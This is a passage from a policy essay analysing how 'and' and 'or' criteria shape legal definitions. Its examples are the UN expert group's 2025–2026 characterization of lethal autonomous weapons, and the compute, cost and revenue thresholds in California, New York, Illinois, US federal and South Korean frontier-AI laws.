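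The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. The Red Cross read "and/or" as making only "identify" optional, so a weapon had to both "select" and "engage" targets to be covered. On this reading, the text already excluded a missile fired at one chosen ship, because the missile doesn't select anything. The two sides still disagreed about loitering munitions that search for a type of target people chose in advance.

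The table shows how each successive wording applies to two weapons, a missile and a munition. A crew fires the missile at a particular ship, and the missile homes in on it. The munition works like the Harpy. People set the search area and a profile of the radars to attack, and the munition finds and attacks matching radars by itself.

| Wording | What the system must do alone | Missile | Munition |
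| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 conclusions | identify, select *or* engage | covered | covered |
| November 2024, read literally | identify *or* select, *and* engage | covered | covered |
| November 2024, as the Red Cross read it | select *and* engage | outside | covered |
| Israel's proposal, March 2025 | identify *and* select, *then* engage | outside | depends on "identify" |
| May 2025 | select *and* engage | outside | covered |
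| December 2025 | all three, but people may set target parameters | probably outside | covered |
| June 2026 | all three, except where people determine the specific target or group | outside | covered, unless its targets count as a "group" |

A literal reading of the November 2024 text supports Israel's complaint, and the munition's result under Israel's own proposal supports the Red Cross's. If "identify" means building the target profile, the munition fails an "all three" test because people built the profile. If it means scanning the area and matching what is there against the profile, the munition passes.

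Sari finds five meanings of "identify" in the group's records: building the profile, matching objects against it, detecting that something is there, confirming that an object is the one already chosen, and deciding that a target is lawful to attack. "Select" is hardly clearer. In 2018 Britain argued that the Phalanx can detect a target that fits its settings but can't both detect and select one by its own reasoning. Sari concludes that drafters should pay less attention to the words that join the functions and more to how the operator and system divide the work. Even with a truly autonomous weapon, people do part of the identifying, because they decide what kind of thing it should look for.

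A drafter can't tell how much an added requirement will shrink a category without knowing what the requirement means. For several years, the delegations were counting requirements without having agreed on their meaning. They sometimes disagreed about the wording too. Supporters of joining the requirements with "and" cited the 2019 conclusions as their authority, but Sari notes that those conclusions use "or".

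A fourth requirement, that the system acts "without intervention" by a human, received less attention in that debate. Germany proposed "without *further* intervention", arguing that the text would otherwise cover only fully autonomous weapons. A strict reader could count switching the weapon on, which somebody always does, as an intervention. The US Defense Department's definition avoids this problem by referring to what the system can do "once activated" without "further" intervention.

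#### The December 2025 text

In May 2025 the Chair dropped "identify", reasoning that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Many delegations liked the shorter text because it had fewer loopholes. Others objected that identification and selection are distinct phases of an attack, and that merging them blurred the line between LAWS and existing weapons.

The Red Cross then proposed a way to restore "identify" without the effect it had feared. It defined identification as scanning an area and matching a person or object against a target profile, and added that a weapon would still meet the definition if people set the profile. The Chair adopted only the second part. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, characterizes LAWS as systems that combine weapons with other technology and "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator.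 Subparagraph A adds that having a human operator set the target's parameters "does not exclude the system from the characterization".

The December text keeps "and", as Israel's side wanted, but it also includes a clause the Red Cross's side wanted, which removes the main consequence of "and". A developer of loitering munitions therefore can't avoid the definition by having an officer type in the target profile. California's amended rifle law similarly kept its list of features but no longer exempted a gun just because its magazine was removed with a tool.

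At the group's session in March 2026, several delegations warned that subparagraph A could extend the definition to fire-and-forget and homing missiles. A crew that fires a missile at one ship also sets the "parameters of the target", and the subparagraph did not distinguish a specific ship from a type of ship. On 5 March the Chair added a sentence to exclude systems when people choose the specific target or targets. By June the sentence excluded systems when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets to be engaged by the system".

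### Paragraph 25 of the September 2026 report

The words "or group of targets" enlarged the exclusion and became the main point of dispute over scope at the group's last session, which began on 31 August 2026. By then, the characterization was paragraph 25 of the draft report, and the sentences on human choice were in subparagraph 25A. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for that session, the ICRC called the paragraph a workable definition and urged states not to reduce its scope.

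In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) session, Ireland calls the exclusion a loophole because of the time and distance a weapon may cover after launch, and says Brazil and Pakistan share its concern. An operator may know which vehicles make up a convoy when the weapon takes off. That knowledge is still good if the weapon arrives five minutes later, but if it searches a wide area for six hours, some of the vehicles may have left and a bus may have joined the road behind them. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the circumstances at the time of the attack, and Ireland, Panama, New Zealand and others supported this.

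Delegations also disagreed about where to put the word "specific". The Chair had suggested "specific group of targets". Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets", which it took to mean that a person has determined each target, because the Chair's wording might still let the weapon find its own targets within a broad category. South Korea agreed with the Chair that moving the word would make it redundant, since the text already mentioned a specific target.

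The Chair kept his version and explained it. Shortly before the group adopted the report, he read out the understandings on which it had proceeded, which appear in a United Nations transcript. The transcript is machine-made, so the official report may differ in small points of wording. It establishes the main parts of paragraph 25 as follows:

- The opening covers a system that "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without human intervention.
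- The first sentence of 25A keeps a system within the characterization even if people determine "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof".
- The second sentence of 25A excludes a system when the people responsible for the attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets".
- 25B concerns weapons used without loss of life.
- 25C leaves the characterization open to future understandings.

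The Chair said that a "specific group" is one the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. A category within which the system decides what to attack isn't a specific group, so a weapon that selects targets from a category is still covered.

That settles the case of the Harpy-like munition, which is covered because it searches for a type of radar, but it doesn't settle every case. Suppose a commander orders a drone to attack "any tank of this model in the valley". Paragraph 25 covers the drone because the order names a category. If the order is instead to attack "the tanks of the 4th Brigade", which has 90 of them spread over 30 kilometres, the brigade looks like a particular formation that people have identified. Paragraph 25 may then not cover the drone, although it still selects which tanks to hit and when, and may hit the same ones. A state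 could change whether the drone is covered by rewording an order, which is much easier than changing a weapon. The Chair's explanation also sets no limit on how long or how far a weapon may search for its group.

#### Capability instead of purpose

The Chair's other understanding, which probably matters more, was that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, so whether the characterization covers a system doesn't depend on its primary function or its designers' purpose. Some delegations had proposed tests based on function or purpose, but the group hadn't adopted them. Ireland had opposed the phrase "designed to" as another loophole.

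A hypothetical attack drone normally requires an operator to confirm every strike. If the enemy jams its radio link, it switches to a second mode, in which it finds and attacks anything that matches a stored profile. A primary-function test would exclude the drone because its primary function is supervised attack. The result of a design-purpose test would depend largely on the manufacturer's own documents. A capability test would cover the drone because it has the second mode, however rarely that mode is used.

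This makes the definition harder to avoid. The developer of Osprey, the hypothetical security agent, could escape an "all" test by adding a person to approve each step. Adding an operator wouldn't exempt the drone, because it could still attack without one. Its manufacturer would have to remove the second mode, which armies want because enemies jam radio links.

Capability is harder to establish than it sounds. The manufacturer might ship the drone with the second mode switched off, when an update of a few megabytes could switch it on. The Chair's statement doesn't address whether such a drone is capable of attacking alone, and inspectors could hardly tell from the outside. A capability test also applies to older weapons. The Phalanx can complete an engagement without its operator, so it is covered unless one accepts Britain's argument that it doesn't really select its targets.

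The opening depends on what a weapon can do, but the exclusion in 25A depends on how people use it in a given attack. The same drone could therefore fall outside the characterization when a crew sends it after one named ship, and inside it when the crew sends it to look for any ship of that class. That may be sensible for rules on how to conduct an attack. It would be a serious weakness in rules on what to build, buy or export, because a state could always say that it intends to use its drones only against specific targets. New York's employers had a similar option when coverage depended on how much weight they gave a score.

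### The word "lethal"

The word "lethal" appears in the group's mandate and in the name of the weapons, and it adds another conjunctive criterion. Depending on how one reads the word, a weapon might have to kill every time it is used, be able to kill, or only be able to cause serious harm of some kind, including damage to objects.

The Red Cross, Sierra Leone and other states wanted to delete the word "lethal". They argued that it has no basis in the laws of war, which protect civilians from injury as well as death, and also protect civilian objects. Israel, the United States and India wanted to keep it. In March 2025 Israel argued that without the word, the talks could spread into subjects outside the convention, such as policing. Israel also opposed defining it, since earlier meetings had shown how much states disagreed about it. The Red Cross offered a compromise that kept "lethal" but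 explained it as covering injury, death, and damage to or destruction of objects.

The Chair's text of May 2025 defined "lethal" as "the capacity to cause death to a person", but in September he removed the definition as unnecessary. Subparagraph B of the GGE on LAWS text of December 2025 instead provides that a LAWS stays within the characterization even if someone can use it without loss of life, for example to destroy objects or cause injury.

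Subparagraph B works well for the Harpy, which targets radars. The Harpy might destroy a radar without hurting anybody, but its warhead can kill, so such a use doesn't take it out of the definition. Subparagraph B is less clear about weapons that can't kill at all. An autonomous device that permanently damages people's hearing but can't kill them is arguably not a "lethal" system, and a clause about how people can use a LAWS doesn't make it one. The Red Cross raised this gap in March 2025, when it asked for any explanation of "lethal" to include weapons that can't cause death but can cause unnecessary suffering.

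At the last session South Korea proposed adding "with lethal force" or "causing death to a person" to the opening of paragraph 25 and leaving 25B unchanged, which it described as a small change that would meet other states' concerns. According to the United Nations transcript, Ireland and New Zealand thought the addition might upset the balance with 25B, and New Zealand suggested that any such addition would need a statement that "lethal" refers to what the weapon is capable of. The Chair's recorded understanding takes the same approach, applying "is capable of" to the manner of engagement as well. On that reading, a state can't take a weapon out of the definition by promising to use it only against equipment.

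In the United Nations transcript, Panama also argues that limiting the definition to weapons that kill would amount to reinterpreting existing law. That seems overstated, because a treaty on lethal weapons wouldn't remove the protection that civilians already have against other weapons, just as a law on frontier models doesn't legalize fraud with small ones. The better practical argument for a wide definition is that the same airframe and software can carry different payloads, so a lethality test could encourage a state to classify the weapon by its current payload.

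### A wide description with few duties

Broad wording was easier to accept because paragraph 25 doesn't ban anything. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) made this point in March 2025, when it argued for a description that covers all systems of concern, with only some of them prohibited and the rest restricted. In its 2026 paper, the ICRC proposed prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons systems "designed or used" so that a person's presence, proximity or contact triggers them, or with a target profile that represents people.

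The ICRC's proposal would ban a LAWS that meets any one of several criteria, whereas China's definition requires a weapon to meet all five of its criteria. The phrase "designed *or* used" means that either a weapon's design or its use can bring it under the ban. The Harpy would stay lawful because it targets radars. A Kargu-2 that hunted retreating soldiers autonomously would be illegal, although it fails at least one and probably several of China's criteria. The ICRC also wanted to restrict all LAWS to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because a bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying civilians by the afternoon.

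The states that disliked the wide description focused on the duties instead. Human Rights Watch reported that Russia, the United States and others insisted on late changes to widely supported provisions. The final report dropped references to the design and development of these weapons, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Austria told a United Nations preparatory meeting the following week that the result was well below its expectations. A definition that is hard to escape survived partly because falling within it had come to have fewer consequences.

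### The November 2026 Review Conference

The group adopted its report by consensus in early September and recommended that the treaty's Review Conference endorse the agreed elements. Türkiye stated for the record that it regarded paragraph 25 as descriptive and that the group's work shouldn't become the basis for a binding treaty.

The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. According to Jurist, a legal news service, opposition from states including the United States and Russia kept the 128 member states from agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to such a treaty, but the decision required consensus. The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. Only after the drafting is finished will states decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding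 framework. The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

The delay affects the definition as well as the treaty. States accepted paragraph 25 in a report that creates no new obligations. Some of them would probably have resisted it if they had expected it to bind them, and they can still do so. The December 2025 text allowed for later changes to the characterization and for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", and paragraph 25C also allows for future understandings. If a binding protocol looks likely, states that own loitering munitions or ship defence guns will have a reason to ask for exclusions by type. Each exclusion would be enough on its own to take a system outside the definition, like the alternative exemptions in the EU's AI Act and unlike the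 cluster munitions exclusion, which requires five safeguards at once.

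## Compute thresholds combined with cost, revenue or capability

Most laws on frontier models start with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, which leaves less room for argument than words like "identify" and "select". President Biden introduced the threshold in an October 2023 executive order as a stopgap until the Commerce Department wrote a more detailed test. The order also set a threshold of 10²³, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had crossed 10²⁶ at the time. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office, but California's legislature had already used the number by then. The bills and laws that use it differ in which other criteria they include and in whether they join them to the threshold with "and" or "or".

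### How California's SB 1047 went from "or" to "and"

SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, had both structures within a few months. The Institute for Law & AI sets out the two versions. The text that the state Senate passed in May covered a model if it met either of these criteria:

- training took more than 10²⁶ operations
- training took enough computing power that the model "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well, on common benchmarks, as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024

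The second criterion was a backstop, an alternative test that covers systems the main one misses. The words "in 2024" fixed the standard of comparison, so a later model would count if it matched what 10²⁶ operations could achieve in 2024, however little computation it had used. An earlier draft had those words in the first criterion, where they might have limited it to models trained that year. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 1047*, describes the words there as a leftover that the bill's author had agreed to remove.

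Critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final text covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations *and* cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. It dropped the capability backstop. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the two versions guarded against opposite errors. The May text covered capable models that used little compute, while the final text excluded models that used a lot of compute but had become cheap to train.

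#### What the cost floor did to the threshold

Let p be the price in dollars of one training operation. A run of C operations costs p × C, so it passes the cost test if C is greater than $100 million divided by p. To be covered, it has to pass the compute test too, so the working threshold is the larger of the two numbers:

max(10²⁶, $100 million / p)

If the bill had joined the two tests with "or", the working threshold would have been the smaller number.

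| Price of 10¹⁸ operations | Cost of 10²⁶ operations | Working threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2.00 | $200 million | 10²⁶ |
| $1.00 | $100 million | 10²⁶ |
| $0.50 | $50 million | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| $0.25 | $25 million | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| $0.10 | $10 million | 10²⁷ |

At $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million, so the compute threshold and the cost floor cover the same models. At higher prices the floor excludes no model that meets the compute threshold, while at lower prices any model that meets the floor also meets the threshold, which makes the threshold redundant. In 2024 a run of 10²⁶ operations cost more than $100 million, so the Institute for Law & AI concluded that the floor made no difference in the short term. The margin was probably thin, though. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour.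 The price is then $1.39 per 10¹⁸ operations, and a run of 10²⁶ costs $139 million. The floor would start to exclude models if that price fell by 28%.

The bill measured cost at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. This sensibly prevented a company with cheap chips from using its lower costs to avoid coverage. But it also meant that as the market price fell, the amount of compute needed to reach the cost threshold rose for every developer.

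The $100 million floor also weakened the regulator. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but changing the floor would have required a new statute. Suppose the price had fallen to $0.25, so that $100 million bought 4 × 10²⁶ operations, and the agency, worried about small but capable models, had lowered the compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵. A model would still have needed 4 × 10²⁶ operations to be covered, because it also had to meet the cost threshold. After such a fall in prices, the agency could have narrowed the category but not widened it.

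Supporters of the bill saw the fixed floor as an advantage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June, presented it as an answer to "misconception", stating that the bill affected only models that cost over $100 million to train and that only the legislature could change that. This slightly understated the bill's reach. The June text set no separate cost floor for fine-tuning, so a company could have come under the bill by spending about $30 million (3 × 10²⁵ operations at $1 per 10¹⁸) on somebody else's covered model. The $10 million floor added later would not have exempted that company, because it makes a difference only when the price falls below about $0.33 per 10¹⁸ operations.

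A cost floor is easy to defend as a promise to universities and start-ups, but harder to defend as a measure of danger, because a model doesn't become safer when chips get cheaper. The best argument for the floor is that by the time anyone can train such a model for $25 million, many developers will already have trained one, so imposing special duties on one more will achieve little.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

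Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in large part because of its focus on model size. California's next attempt, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and has neither SB 1047's cost floor nor its capability backstop. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and applies its strictest duties only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

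The term "foundation model" adds further criteria. New York's law, which copies California's approach, requires that the model be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output *and* adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Requiring all three is useful because it excludes the public institute's weather model, which a compute threshold alone would cover. A developer of a general chatbot could hardly avoid meeting the criteria without ruining the product.

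SB 53 also uses revenue differently from the invented law in the Kestrel example, which did not cover developers with too little revenue. Under SB 53, a company with low revenue that trains a frontier model is still a "frontier developer" and has some duties. The other duties apply only to developers with enough revenue.

#### New York's first version

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) contains the text she signed, which had two routes to becoming a frontier model:

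- training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and the computing cost more than $100 million
- the developer made the model by "knowledge distillation" from a model that met the first test, at a computing cost of more than $5 million

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce a large "teacher" model's answers to many questions. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability at a small fraction of the cost. The second route therefore addressed one particular way of producing a capable model while staying under the compute threshold.

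In practice, the Act's second route to counting as a frontier model, distillation, mostly covered leading laboratories that distilled their own models. The Act's duties applied only to a "large developer", which must have trained at least one frontier model *and* spent over $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. Any company that qualified by the first route had already spent that much. If a company distilled somebody else's frontier model for $10 million, the student counted as a frontier model, but the company had no duties until it had made at least ten more like it.

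The definition of distillation also had gaps. It required a "supervised" technique, a student smaller than its teacher, and similar or equivalent abilities. A developer could therefore try to avoid coverage by using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or by making the student as large as the teacher. The teacher also had to qualify by the first route, so the definition excluded a student of a student.

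#### The March 2026 amendments

Hochul objected that the original bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert, reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

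Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amendments removed both the cost floor and the distillation route. Removing the cost floor, a requirement joined with "and", tends to widen coverage, while removing the distillation route, an alternative joined with "or", tends to narrow it.

| Change | Effect on coverage |
| --- | --- |
| The $100 million cost floor goes | wider |
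| The distillation route goes | narrower |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward 10²⁶ | wider |
| "Large" depends on revenue instead of spending on compute | wider for some companies, narrower for others |

The third change may matter most. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article on the legal use of such thresholds, notes that there is no agreed way to measure training compute, and that most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the first and longest stage. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and another 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. By the usual measure, the model is below the threshold. Under the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ and the model is covered. Developers now use reinforcement learning to make models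 reason at length, so counting it keeps the compute figure closer to what it is meant to represent.

The new text also has a gap, because it defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on the model to meet the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and publishes it, and an unconnected company trains it further with another 6 × 10²⁵. The result is a frontier model, because the combined total meets the threshold. But on a plain reading, neither company used enough to be a frontier developer, so nobody has a frontier developer's duties. The companies could not avoid the duties by arranging this together, because the Act counts a group "acting in concert" as one person. The rule has a good purpose, which is to keep these duties off someone who downloads a frontier model and adjusts it slightly.

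The Act's main civil penalty applies only to *large* frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but they don't face that penalty if they fail to do so.

A revenue threshold also takes effect with a delay. New York uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that sold nothing in 2026 and $4 billion of AI services in 2027 would become "large" only in 2028. Counting the revenue of affiliates, such as a parent company, at least stops a rich firm from avoiding the threshold by training its models in a subsidiary with no sales.

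### Illinois, Congress and South Korea

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in the summer of 2026. Its definitions match California's, but it also requires independent audits of large developers. According to DLA Piper (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws together as a de facto national standard, since developers of leading models operate everywhere.

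Several state laws together work like criteria joined with "or", because a model is regulated if any one of them covers it. These three laws all use the same test, so the second and third add almost nothing to coverage. A developer that keeps a model below 10²⁶ operations avoids all three. If Illinois had chosen a capability test instead, the three together would have been much harder to avoid, but also more burdensome to comply with.

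#### The federal draft and the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Its definition of "frontier model" matches California's, as Maldonado says, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the two differ in who must comply. Under the draft, a developer counts as a "frontier developer" only if it has more than $50 million in revenue, whereas California uses revenue to sort developers it already covers.

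The draft would also have blocked for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. A company with a very large model and hardly any sales would have been outside the federal rules, while the state laws that currently cover it could have been blocked.

The sponsors dropped that condition in July, when they introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the bill, H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), as a stand-alone measure drawn from the draft. Under the bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), anyone who trains a frontier model is a frontier developer, whatever their revenue. The two tiers above that each have a test of revenue *and* a test of spending on AI development.

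| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Large" in California, New York and Illinois | over $500 million | no test | previous year |
| "Large" in the FRONTIER Act | over $50 million | at least $1 billion | past 36 months |
| "Very large" in the FRONTIER Act | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion | past 36 months |

The federal and state definitions of a "large" company each cover some companies that the other leaves out. A laboratory that has $200 million in annual revenue and spends $2 billion on AI is large only under the federal bill, while a software company that has $3 billion in annual revenue and has spent $700 million on AI over three years is large only under the state laws. For identifying companies that are advancing the technology, spending seems a better guide than revenue. It is also hard to disguise, because the bill counts it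 regardless of how the company accounts for it. Officials would check the totals at the start of every month, so a company with sudden success would move up to the large tier within weeks instead of waiting for the next calendar year.

The bill is less well designed for a change in technology. It would require a Commerce Department official to set each threshold at the level that best includes models and developers posing catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". But the official could only *increase* the thresholds. Better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less computation, so the official might find that the compute threshold was too high and have no power to lower it. SB 1047's cost floor would have had the same effect by accident once prices fell.

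Congress had not passed any of this by the autumn. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

#### South Korea's extra conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, goes further than the American laws in joining criteria with "and". Under its enforcement decree, the safety duties for high-performance AI apply only to a system that meets all of these conditions:

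- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations in total
- it uses the most advanced AI technology of the day
- its risks could broadly and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights

A model must meet every condition to be covered, and the Korean government said when the law took effect that no model, Korean or foreign, did. Compute alone probably doesn't explain this, because xAI's Grok 3 had passed 10²⁶ eleven months earlier, by outside estimates. Either the government didn't accept the estimates or the other two conditions kept the category empty. Those two conditions are matters of judgement, so a developer with a model far above the compute threshold can still argue that it uses last year's technology, or that its safeguards keep the risk from being serious. Officials could also quickly bring models into the category by interpreting those conditions more broadly, which leaves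 developers less certain about their duties than a compute threshold alone would.

### Four models under six definitions

Four hypothetical models show where the American definitions differ. Computing costs $1 per 10¹⁸ operations for three of them. The second model, the cheap run, comes a few years later, when the price has dropped to $0.25.

| Invented model | Training operations | Computing cost | Developer's yearly revenue | Developer's AI spending over three years |
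| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagship | 5 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| Cheap run | 2 × 10²⁶ | $50 million | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| Distilled model | 10²⁵ | $10 million | $800 million | $1.2 billion |
| Start-up's model | 3 × 10²⁶ | $300 million | $5 million | $1.5 billion |

Another company trained the distilled model on the flagship's outputs without permission, and the distilled model can do nearly everything the flagship can. The start-up relies on its investors' money to operate.

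| Definition | Flagship | Cheap run | Distilled model | Start-up's model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | covered | covered | probably covered | covered |
| SB 1047, final text | covered | outside | outside | covered |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | covered | outside | covered, but no duties | covered |
| California, Illinois and the amended RAISE Act | full duties | full duties | outside | lighter duties |
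| Great American AI Act draft | full duties | full duties | outside | outside |
| FRONTIER Act | heaviest duties | full duties | outside | lighter duties |

Every definition covers the flagship, so the choice of structure hardly matters for the best-known models. The cheap run is excluded only where there is a cost floor. The start-up's model would have been subject to full duties under the two older laws, which based coverage on the developer's spending on computing, but is subject to fewer or none under the newer ones, which base it on revenue. Summaries that describe the New York amendments as a move toward California's language easily obscure this change of policy.

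Only the May 2024 text of SB 1047 would probably have imposed duties on the maker of the distilled model. Its backstop applied if the *quantity of computing power* was large enough to expect such performance, and the company could have argued that 10²⁵ operations might not be enough without a teacher model. A regulator would answer that the backstop also referred to benchmarks, and that a model distilled from the flagship could be expected to score well on them. A criterion based directly on the model's scores would have avoided the dispute.

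### How many models are above 10²⁶

Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10²⁶ operations, in February 2025. As of May 2026, only a handful of models were believed to have done so (Sexton, 2026, *What Are Frontier AI Models?*), though the number has probably grown since. More than 30 models had already passed the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ by June 2025. These figures are outsiders' estimates, because leading developers rarely publish their training compute.

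The research group Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and 239 by 2030, with the number roughly doubling each year. Maldonado objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will cover a couple of hundred, most of them far behind the 2030 frontier.

The objection is right about models but weaker for companies. A laboratory with ten frontier models needs only one safety framework under the state laws, and many of the 239 models will come from firms that already have one. Newcomers with less than $500 million in revenue would have only the lighter duties. New York requires them to report details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, which most developers publish anyway. The heavier duties would apply to newcomers with large revenues from other business, such as a bank or carmaker that trains its own big general-purpose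 model.

SB 1047's cost floor was meant to address this kind of growth and would have slowed it. The state laws rely instead on reviews of their definitions. California's law requires a yearly reassessment, though changing the threshold still takes a new statute. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official could raise the threshold by regulation every two years or sooner. This would address the problem better than a fixed cost floor because the official can consider what models of a given size can do.

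### Capable models below the line

Failing to cover a dangerous model is harder to see than the opposite error, since nobody counts the dangerous models that the laws leave out. Developers can keep a capable model below a training-compute threshold by using better algorithms, distilling a larger model, or using more computation when the model runs.

Algorithms improve even when developers aren't trying to avoid a law. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that, for language models, algorithmic improvements are equivalent to doubling training compute about every nine months. If that rate has held, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in mid-2024 takes about 10²⁵ at the end of 2026. DeepSeek's V3, the strong open-weight model trained on H800 chips, was an early sign of this trend. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a piece of a word) and was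 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ threshold.

The same arithmetic weakens the case for the backstop in SB 1047's May 2024 text. Its standard was fixed at the 2024 level, so by now it would cover models that cost about $10 million to train, even if computing had not got any cheaper. After another three years at the same rate, that figure would be about $600,000, which thousands of companies and university departments could afford. The "and" version would have missed a growing number of capable models, while the "or" version would have covered a growing number of ordinary ones. If the standard moved with the technology, for example by tracking the best models of the previous year, coverage would grow more slowly, but the rule would stop covering older models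 that are still as dangerous as when they were new.

#### Distillation

Maldonado lists distillation among several ways to derive a capable model without a large training run. The others are quantization (storing the parameters less precisely), pruning (deleting the less useful ones) and sparse upcycling (rebuilding a model so that only part of it works on each input). Some of these methods avoid the 2026 laws better than others. Under New York's text, a model's compute includes the original training run and any material modification. A quantized copy of the flagship therefore still counts as having used 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A distilled student trained from scratch doesn't, because it is a new model whose only link to the flagship is that it learned from the flagship's answers.

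The EU's AI Act counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but this may add little to a distilled model's total. Suppose the flagship uses 500 billion parameters at a time and writes a trillion tokens for the student to learn from. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes 10²⁴ operations, which raises the student's total from 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁵. To put the student over the threshold, a law would have to count the flagship's own training or cover distilled models by name, as New York did until March 2026. Counting the flagship's training could bring in almost any new model, because much of the text on the internet now comes from frontier models and almost any new model learns something from it.

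#### Computation at the time of use

A model's ability can vary with the same training compute, depending on whether the developer has it answer at once, reason for an hour, or make a hundred attempts and keep the best. Maldonado argues that training compute has therefore become a poor measure for reasoning models, which use much of their computation to answer each query. The amended New York text partly addresses this by counting the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, but it can't count the reasoning itself, which happens after release and varies by customer.

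Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate of how much training a developer could replace in this way suggests a large loophole, but using it would be expensive for a popular product. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, using a hundred times more computation raises the cost to a dollar, which is too much for a free chatbot. Someone who wants to break into a bank's network needs only a few very good answers, so the price would matter little to them. A developer is therefore unlikely to escape the law this way with its main product, but a model below the threshold might still be dangerous when used by someone willing to wait for better answers.

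The software around a model also makes a system more capable. Sexton points out that agentic systems such as OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw are not themselves frontier models, and that rules on models won't cover them. The developer of a covered model still has duties when an agent runs on it. But nobody has duties for a highly capable agent if its model falls below the compute threshold, as one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would.

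#### Does it matter?

One view is that new dangers should appear first in the largest models, whose developers have to look for them and report them. Other people would then have a year or two to prepare before models below the compute threshold pose the same dangers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* makes a version of this argument, and treats a threshold as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny and needs regular updating.

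A compute threshold works for dangers that people can defend against before smaller models pose them. If a frontier model can find flaws in widely used software, companies can repair the flaws before smaller models find them. The threshold works much less well for biological weapons, because preparing a vaccine or a stockpile takes longer than training a distilled model. The state laws define catastrophic risk by absolute amounts of harm, such as more than 50 deaths, and a model two years behind the frontier can cause that much harm as easily as a new one. For these dangers, a compute threshold covers the first developer to reach an ability but not those who later reach it with less compute.

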